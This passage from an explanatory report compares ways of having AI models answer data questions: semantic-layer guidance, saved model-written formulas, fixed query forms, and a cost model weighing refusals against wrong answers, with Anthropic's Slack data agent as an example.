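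Written guidance also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's test accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month because the data changed daily while the guidance stayed the same. Anthropic then moved the guidance into the same repository as the data models and added an automatic warning for data-model changes that don't update it. About 90% of data-model changes now include an update to the guidance, and accuracy is back to about 95%. Anthropic made other improvements too, so the recovery can't be credited to the shared repository alone. The earlier drop is still one of the few direct measurements of how much outdated descriptions can reduce accuracy.

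The share of questions that the semantic layer answers is the most actionable number that Anthropic's data team tracks, according to *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026). When it falls for one part of the business, the cause is nearly always that the guidance has gone out of date or that people have started asking questions the layer doesn't cover.

#### Formulas that the model writes once

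Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, let the model write a calculation but run it without the model from then on. Their example uses a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and asks which five species caused the most expensive damage:

1. Software describes the table in about 4,000 bytes, listing its columns, value ranges and a few sample values. The table itself is about 300 times larger.
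2. The model receives the description and the question, but no rows. It writes a short program, which Pawlak and colleagues call a formula, and names the columns it depends on.
3. The user's computer runs the formula on the full table. Canada geese come first, with $15.4 million in damage over 190 collisions.
4. The user checks the formula and saves it. When next year's file arrives, software confirms that the columns exist and runs the same formula again.

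The fourth step separates this from ordinary text-to-SQL, where the agent usually writes a new query each time. A saved formula gives the same result for the same data, and repeating it takes no tokens. Pawlak and colleagues cite a similar system, Compiled AI, which after about 17 uses became cheaper than calling a model every time.

The formula doesn't have to be a program. In a more restricted version, the model fills in a fixed form, and trusted software does the calculation. For the phone models with the most crashed sessions, the form might look like this:

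```json
{"groupBy": "phone_model",
 "measures": {"crashes": {"sum": "crashed"}},
 "orderBy": "crashes", "limit": 5}
```

This version needs no sandbox because the computer never runs the model's output as code. But it can do only what the form allows, so it is similar to the tool with more arguments.

A saved formula resembles a registry entry that a model drafted and a user approved. The user may not be able to judge the code, and two managers could save different formulas under the name "crash rate", so Pawlak and colleagues say a shared collection needs governance. The check on column names also does not detect changes in what a column means. If next year's file gives costs in thousands of dollars, the formula will run normally and report damage at a thousandth of its true value. A compiled metric would have the same problem if the definition of a session changed.

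Keeping rows away from the model protects confidential data, though the description can still reveal sample values. It also rules out tasks that require reading the data, such as judging the tone of customer complaints.

### Which questions suit which approach

A company can compare refusals with wrong answers by estimating what each one costs. Suppose the registry covers a share c of the questions people ask and always answers those correctly, while text-to-SQL attempts everything and gets a share p right. If a refusal costs R and a wrong answer costs W, the average costs per question are:

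```
declared metrics only:   (1 − c) × R
text-to-SQL only:        (1 − p) × W

declared metrics cost less if   W / R  >  (1 − c) / (1 − p)
```

On dbt's original tables, c was 8/11 and p was 0.645, so the threshold is 0.273 / 0.355, or about 0.77. Declared metrics therefore do less harm on average there, even if a wrong answer is slightly less harmful than a refusal. If the registry covered only 30% of questions and better tables raised text-to-SQL to 90%, the threshold would be 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. A wrong figure in a report to investors could easily do more than seven times as much harm as a delay, but one in an engineer's first look at a bug probably wouldn't, because the engineer would check it before acting.

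By the same reasoning, falling back to SQL for uncovered questions is better than refusing them when W / R is below 1 / (1 − q), where q is the share of those questions that SQL gets right. Sonnet got 70% of dbt's three uncovered questions right, which gives a limit of about 3.3. Marking an answer as unreviewed can lower W if people read the label and check the number.

For the invented company, the choices might be:

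| Request | Suitable approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's crash rate in a weekly report | Declared metric | The question recurs, and readers can't check the figure |
| Crash rate by phone model and app version | Metric tool with grouping arguments | The formula stays the same and only the breakdown changes |
| An engineer's hunch about storage and crashes | Text-to-SQL with written definitions | Nobody foresaw the question, and the engineer can read the query |
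| The same analysis of a confidential file every month | Saved formula | The work repeats, and the rows shouldn't reach the model |
| Collecting results from dozens of tool calls | Code that calls declared tools | Intermediate results would fill the context |

Access rules can override these choices. If different managers are allowed to see different regions, text-to-SQL is suitable only where the database itself enforces row-level security for each user. Anthropic's Slack agent instead queries the warehouse through one shared account, so everyone in a channel can ask about anything the account can read. The data team therefore limits the account to reviewed tables, hides columns of personal data from it, and decides which channels the agent may join.
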